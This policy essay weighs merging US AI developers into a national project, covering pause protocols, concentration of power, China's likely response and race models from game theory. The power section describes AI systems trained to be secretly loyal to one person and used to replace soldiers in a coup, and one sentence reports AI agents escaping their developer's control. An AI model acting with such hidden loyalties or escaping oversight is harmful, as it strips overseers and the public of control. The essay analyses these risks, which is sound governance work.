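Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a national project that would stay careful if it had no rivals. She proposes seven features, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Nobody has tried these features on an AI project, although many have precedents in other dangerous industries.

The right-hand column compares them with the checks that competing companies provide, which she does not do herself.

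| Feature | What it would require | Check from competition that it could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, extra reports when models grow or show listed abilities, and a protected way to dissent | Staff who can quit and join a more careful rival |
| Pause protocols | Authority for technical staff to halt a training run at once | None |
| Board oversight | Independent experts with the legal power to refuse a new model | Customers and investors who can go elsewhere |
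| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to examine the safety work and another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | Rivals and outside testers looking for faults |
| Geopolitics division | A separate body to track foreign progress and plan for crises | None |
| Verification project | Research on how to check that states obey an AI agreement | None |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how much authority AI researchers get and how far they speed up the work | None |

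Pauses would benefit most from a merger because, as Hastings-Woodhouse argues, no careless domestic rival could take advantage of them. A junior researcher could halt a run but would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She compares this to the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line.

To start again, technical staff would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing is safe. The board would require one before training, after the first stage of training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and each time the model received more access. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that pauses would probably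 be necessary and that following her rules would delay AGI.

The founders' choices offer a practical way to judge a project's intentions. Founders who gave the board the power to say no and planned for long delays would probably use their freedom for safety, while founders who adopted the same seven headings but announced a date for AGI probably wouldn't.

The substitutes for competition are weaker than competition itself. Someone who disagreed with a decision could complain anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the complaint, as happens at the American nuclear regulator. That would help, but when developers compete, an engineer at Anthropic who loses an argument can also go to work for Google and build something safer there. Internal auditors, like NASA's safety staff, work inside the organisation and make enemies there when they find a fault, whereas a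 rival gains customers by exposing one.

Hastings-Woodhouse warns that, without strong safeguards, organisations tend to favour people who are more relaxed about the danger. She would therefore separate the team that estimates risk from the people who manage it, and keep the analysts who track China away from the people building AGI, so that nobody has a reason to exaggerate China's progress. She would also let the board inspect data centres and talk to staff.

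### Concentration of power

All seven features assume that the people in charge want to prevent a disaster. They might also want power for themselves. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging is probably harmful, mainly because of concentration of power, which would remain a problem even if the project's AI systems worked exactly as intended.

A leader who wants to seize power illegally usually needs the help of thousands of people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Very capable AI systems could do much of that work instead, and somebody who controlled their training could make them secretly loyal to one person. If there were five developers, a would-be dictator might still find one willing to help, but the other four would have systems of similar strength and staff who could recognise what was happening. If they all merged into a single project, nobody outside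 it would have such systems or staff.

A merger would leave fewer experts outside the project, because it would want to hire nearly everybody who understands frontier models. Its secrecy rules would bind them, so journalists, judges and legislators would have trouble finding anyone who was both well informed and free to speak. The government could also silence particular people. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the commission's final decision rested on his character and associations. He could no longer advise on secret weapons work, and he had no other American programme to join.

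The president would also have more control over the project than over any company. Today a president who wants an AI system to spy on opponents has to persuade a company, whose managers can refuse, go to court or tell the press. The director of a national project could refuse too, but a president with the power to dismiss the director would appoint a more willing replacement.

A single project would leave everyone else with less access to powerful AI. At present, a business or university that one company turns away can usually buy a similar model from another. A single project could decide who gets its best systems, when and on what terms, and the government could keep the strongest for itself. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends distributing capabilities among several groups so that each can check the others, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks. Supporters of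 merging would add that those risks include biological weapons, which is why some of them want fewer people to have the strongest models.

A charter could address each of these dangers by requiring the project to sell its models to everybody, admit outside inspectors and test for secret loyalties. But a government can usually withdraw rules it has written. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results, and President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general as one of the project's auditors. Inspectors general investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them, also in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not give them their jobs back.

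Competition between developers is harder to abolish than a safeguard, because the government would have to take over several rich companies, whose owners, staff and customers would fight the attempt in public. Competition is also slow to restore. If a country merged its developers and regretted it, the government would have to divide the chips, researchers and models, and the people who controlled the project would have good reason to object. A safeguard that Congress wrote into law would last longer than a presidential order, but it would still depend on officials who were willing to enforce it.

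Supporters of merging reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a handful of technology companies train the frontier models. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly objects that a few private companies decide who can work at the frontier, although he wants a well-funded public research commons that could compete with them, not a merger. Nobody elected these companies' chief executives, and a company whose AI could replace soldiers and officials might attempt a coup too. A national project would at least answer to voters, legislators and courts.

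This is a fair criticism of the companies, and it would be decisive if the choice were between one company and one democratic project. But the five companies can check one another, and the government can check all of them. A national project would have a better claim to legitimacy than any of them, but if its leaders abused their power, the government would have to restrain a project it owned and might depend on.

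## How the rival bloc would respond

Supporters of merging expect it to lengthen the American lead over China, while critics expect China to respond in ways that shorten that lead. Both predictions are plausible.

In the optimistic scenario, the American project pulls further ahead, tighter security stops Chinese developers from copying its models, and the project's leaders have time to pause when its systems become dangerous.

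In the other chain, Chinese intelligence agencies notice that America's best researchers and chips are moving to a few guarded sites. Officials in Beijing conclude that the United States is seeking an advantage China could never reverse. They merge their own developers, order more spying or make it harder for America to get chips. America's lead shrinks, so it no longer dares to slow down.

The outcome depends on how far ahead the United States is, how much faster China could go, and what its leaders think they would lose by coming second.

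### How far China trails

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI fell sharply during 2026. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

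By early December the gap looked much larger than in January, when it was four points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

American developers had released several stronger models, which raised their best score by seven points in just over a month, while China's best score rose by one. Artificial Analysis had also changed its test to give more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks that models carry out as agents. Huxiu says the new test exposed Chinese models' weaknesses in scientific research and software engineering.

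Private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, are a better test because a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks to compare closed models with open ones, whose trained weights anyone can download. The open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The best open models are now Chinese, so these figures are a rough guide to how far behind China is.

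Other estimates in months fall in the same range. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. A lead of four to nine months is therefore a reasonable guess, although it leaves out any models that developers on either side have built but not released.

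China is much further behind in computing power. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American developer has the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek. This exaggerates the gap between the two countries, because DeepSeek is much smaller than Alibaba and ByteDance. China can also make some of its own chips. In June the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained without any Nvidia hardware (Gul, 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*).

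A pause would use up the leading bloc's lead, but it could also slow the rival. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the Americans slowed down. Some of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data. The rest comes from America, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy, and a seven-month lead might last longer than seven months.

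If developers merged into a secret project that did not sell its best model, Chinese developers could not train their own models on its answers. But separate companies could also keep their best models private, or get better at detecting customers who train other models on the answers.

### Would China merge its developers?

Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and says they compete with one another as fiercely as they do with foreign rivals. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai came out of a university. Gul thinks this variety makes China harder to beat, because it would stay near the frontier even if one or two companies failed badly. If Chinese officials agree, they may prefer to respond to an American merger by giving several developers more money and chips.

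The Chinese government could merge the country's leading AI developers if it wanted to. In 2015 it combined the country's two big train makers, CSR and CNR, partly because they had been undercutting each other abroad. But the state controlled both train makers, while the leading AI developers are mostly private companies with their own businesses to protect.

China may have more to gain from merging than America does, because its chips are spread among more owners. Gan's formula for pooled chips implies that merging ten equal developers would shorten an 18-month takeoff period to about eight months, while merging three would shorten it only to twelve and a half. The real difference would be smaller, because Chinese developers are far from equal, their chips come from several makers, and they publish so many of their models that they already share much of what a merger would pool. Even so,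 a Chinese merger might more than cancel out the American one.

In October 2026 China moved towards treating AI as a strategic technology. It proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, AsiaOne reported. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk. The rules restrict exports but don't bring Chinese developers together.

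Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and note that America has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China. The October draft only slightly weakens the point about controls. Rendall and colleagues also warn that American talk of a race could push China into one.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how both sides might consolidate. In the scenario, China begins merging its AI research in mid-2026 because it has too few chips to keep up. It gathers much of its computing power beside a nuclear power station, and its spies steal the leading American model early in 2027. America retaliates with cyberattacks. In one of the two endings, the president makes the weaker American companies give their chips to the strongest.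 The scenario is not evidence that governments would behave like this, and the Chinese merger had not happened by December 2026.

### Theft, chips and war

China could respond by trying harder to steal American models instead of building a better project of its own. Forethought points out that a very large merged project might be easier to infiltrate than several small ones, since every extra building and employee gives spies another opportunity. Even if the merged project were better guarded, its security would stop weaker thieves first, so a merger is more likely to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most resources and the strongest motive.

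If China stole a model but lacked the chips to improve it, it would catch up only briefly. Gan assumes that research pace rises with the square root of compute, so a developer with one thirty-sixth of its rival's compute would do research at a sixth of the pace and soon fall behind again. But the Americans would have lost the lead they had meant to use for safety work, and they would not know whether China could steal the next model too.

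The rival bloc could also respond by slowing the Americans down. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would stop new advanced chips from reaching American data centres, though existing chips would keep working. If a developer's supply stopped at the start of the takeoff period, Gan's formula implies it would need about 32 months instead of 18. China would lose less because it already has trouble buying these chips.

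China could also apply pressure without using its navy, by restricting exports of rare earths, metals required for chip-making equipment. It announced broad controls on these exports in October 2025 and suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce, but it could impose them again.

China might also attack. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think this is most likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They add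 that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

Their paper describes three risks: the other country winning the race, war, and people losing control of the AI, in which case both countries lose. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner for assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then persuade or force China to accept American safety rules. His plan to use the American lead to work on safety would work only if China let the United States keep that lead.

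### How much safety a lead can buy

Gan's model has no foreign rival, but a limit on how long a common rule may delay the companies can stand in for one. With a limit of 12 months, the rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, against 6 per cent without a limit. Gan's results for other research shares, combined with the formula for the length of the period, give the risk for other delays:

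| Delay beyond the 18 months of a full race | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| 4 months | 25% | 66% |
| 10 months | 10% | 52% |
| 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| 15 months | 5% | 40% |
| 51 months | 0.06% | 6% |

In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later stage by nearly two-thirds. The total danger falls by less because a slower developer is exposed to it for longer. A longer takeoff period changes little. If the full race lasted 36 months instead of 18, the risk would be 43 per cent with a 12-month limit and 4 per cent without it.

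On these figures, a merger would have only a limited benefit from ending commercial racing. With a seven-month lead, the risk would be about 60 per cent, so removing every domestic rival would lower it by about 15 percentage points out of a possible 69. If the merger lengthened the lead to 13 months and China did not respond, the risk would fall to about 45 per cent. If China's response cut the lead to four months, the risk would be 66 per cent, higher than if the companies had stayed separate under a common rule and kept their seven-month lead.

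Those estimates depend on the Americans using the whole lead for safety, though critics of national projects doubt they would. They also leave out the effect of pooled chips on the length of the takeoff period, and they rely on Gan's assumption that a full race is extremely dangerous. Still, a rule that both blocs obeyed would not be limited by the length of the lead, so an agreement with China could be worth more than either a merger or a domestic rule.

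### When two rivals can pace each other

Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can restrain themselves if the danger is high enough, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, a full race, and can change it at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. After that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits rise with its own capability *A* at rate α and fall with its rival's capability *B* at a smaller rate β, so they are proportional to *e*<sup>α*A* − β*B*</sup>.

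Suppose the danger is a constant hazard λ whenever a firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). This gives three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth is worth the danger to both firms, and they cannot keep up a slow pace together.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if it knew its rival would keep racing, so a permanent race is not an equilibrium.
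- Between those values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do.

One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1, *g* = ½ and a danger equivalent to λ = 0.9, which lies between the limits of 0.5 and 1. If the firms start level, each values its future at 0.40 times its present rate of profit when both pace, and at about 0.345 when both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither will slow down first unless it expects the other to follow.

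In the model's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it draws level while the leader waits, and then both hold back together. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept this, because the United States would have to let China catch up first. If safety is too far behind the leader's capability, the leader loses so much by waiting that it prefers to race forever.

Hidden progress makes restraint even harder. In another version of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay *L*, when the rival deploys its models. A cheating firm can race for that long before its rival notices, gaining a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. In the middle case, when the hazard never rises above (1 − *g*)α, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. For the numbers above and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.6 units of time, the time it would take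 two racing firms to nearly double their profits.

Companies reveal much of their progress every few months because they want to sell it. A secret national project could go years without revealing anything, so merging might remove the conditions that let the two blocs pace each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside developers could shorten the delay before progress is revealed. To reassure China, the evaluators would have to report to someone it trusted.

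### When a shared catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two states are close to AGI, and one of them is about to deploy it. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the second state receives a share *S*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*, whichever of them caused it. Deploying costs *I*. The expected payoffs are

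Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a state would rather lead or follow. If the follower gets nothing, leading is better whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

For example, let *V* = 6, π = ½, *D* = 10 and *I* = 1. The leader expects to lose 3 and the follower to lose 5. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it first. Tan calls this the "suicide region". With the other values fixed, it covers every prize *V* between 2 and 12. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the region would stretch from 2 to 22, because deploying would be a losing bet for larger prizes too, while the incentive to be first would stay the same.

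Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that decides not to strike first can expect to survive, so the possible destruction counts only against striking. With the same numbers, a state would attack only if the prize for a successful first strike exceeded 12.

The race gets worse if a government trusts itself more than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has a 55 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, the smallest prize for which it would deploy first falls from 2 to about 0.9. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more it wants to be in charge. Aschenbrenner's case for an American project includes some of this reasoning.

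Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether danger encourages restraint because the rivals in their models face different choices. In Tan's comparison, a state that waits ends up as the follower because its rival deploys, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival may wait too. Tan's model therefore fits the last days of a race between states that cannot observe or trust each other. There is more room for agreement earlier. Tan cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable before the race begins if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

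Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The events of 2026 do not fit this prediction well, since OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents escaped, and the American and Chinese governments began preparing a dialogue. But neither government has yet had to give up anything it valued, so the prediction may still turn out right.

One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. As *S* rises towards one half, coming second becomes almost as good as coming first. In the example above, the suicide region disappears when the loser receives about 45 per cent of the prize. This remedy depends on the winner keeping its promise to share when it has the most power to break it.

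### How the Soviet Union answered the American bomb

The Soviet Union began its bomb programme before Hiroshima, but on a small scale. In 1941 its spies obtained the findings of Britain's MAUD committee. The next year the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin. That September the government ordered work on uranium to resume, and in 1943 Igor Kurchatov took charge of a new laboratory in Moscow. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff and very little uranium.

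Stalin therefore knew about the Allied effort for years without trying to match it. The war against Germany took most of the Soviet Union's resources, and some officials suspected that the spies' reports were a trick. The agreement that joined the British and American projects in August 1943 did not change this.

The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to speed up the Soviet atomic bomb project. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, he set up a special committee under his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it first claim on the country's materials and labour, including prisoners. Igor Kurchatov's team started a reactor in December 1946 and exploded a bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

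Spying helped the Soviet Union a good deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave it a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Kurchatov's team closely copied it. Soviet physicists also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. Historians usually estimate that the spies saved the Soviet program a year or two. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build factories, which took most of the four years. A country that had stolen an AI model might likewise be delayed by the need for chips.

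Fuchs reached Los Alamos as a member of the British team, so pooling the British and American projects gave the Soviet Union one of its best sources. If five AI companies merged their projects, a single spy might learn all of their secrets instead of mainly those of one company.

The Soviet bomb project supports critics of merging in one respect. Once Stalin believed the American advantage was real, he put a single state project ahead of almost everything else. But he was reacting to a bomb that had destroyed a city, not to how the Americans had organised their scientists. China's leaders already know what AI can do, so they would learn less about the technology from a merger than Stalin learned from Hiroshima, though they might learn more about American intentions.

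A country that is behind has reason to fear that a treaty will keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs, and the two countries reached no agreement.

### Are two projects easier to bind by treaty?

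Supporters of merging can argue that even if China matched a single American project with one of its own, a treaty would have to restrain only two projects. Each government could stop its own project with an order, and inspectors would have a few large sites to watch instead of dozens of companies. Gan's finding that rivals copy restraint more readily when there are only two of them also supports this argument.

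The Cold War offers some support for this. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Both governments fully controlled their own weapons, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is harder to count. Better methods may also eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and a treaty between two projects would not bind anyone else who tried. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

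States have also made treaties that cover private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, international inspectors can visit thousands of commercial chemical plants. The governments that joined passed laws requiring chemical companies to declare certain chemicals and admit the inspectors, and they did so without merging the companies.

A single state project can also be very good at cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. The convention had no inspectors. With one employer and strict secrecy, few people could expose the programme, and the West learned its full extent only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989.

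America would have to merge its developers first and hope for a treaty afterwards. In the meantime, China would see only a larger and more secretive rival. China would then have to merge dozens of companies before there were two projects for a treaty to bind. If the two governments could agree on inspectors able to check how chips were used, they could send those inspectors to the existing companies without waiting for either merger.
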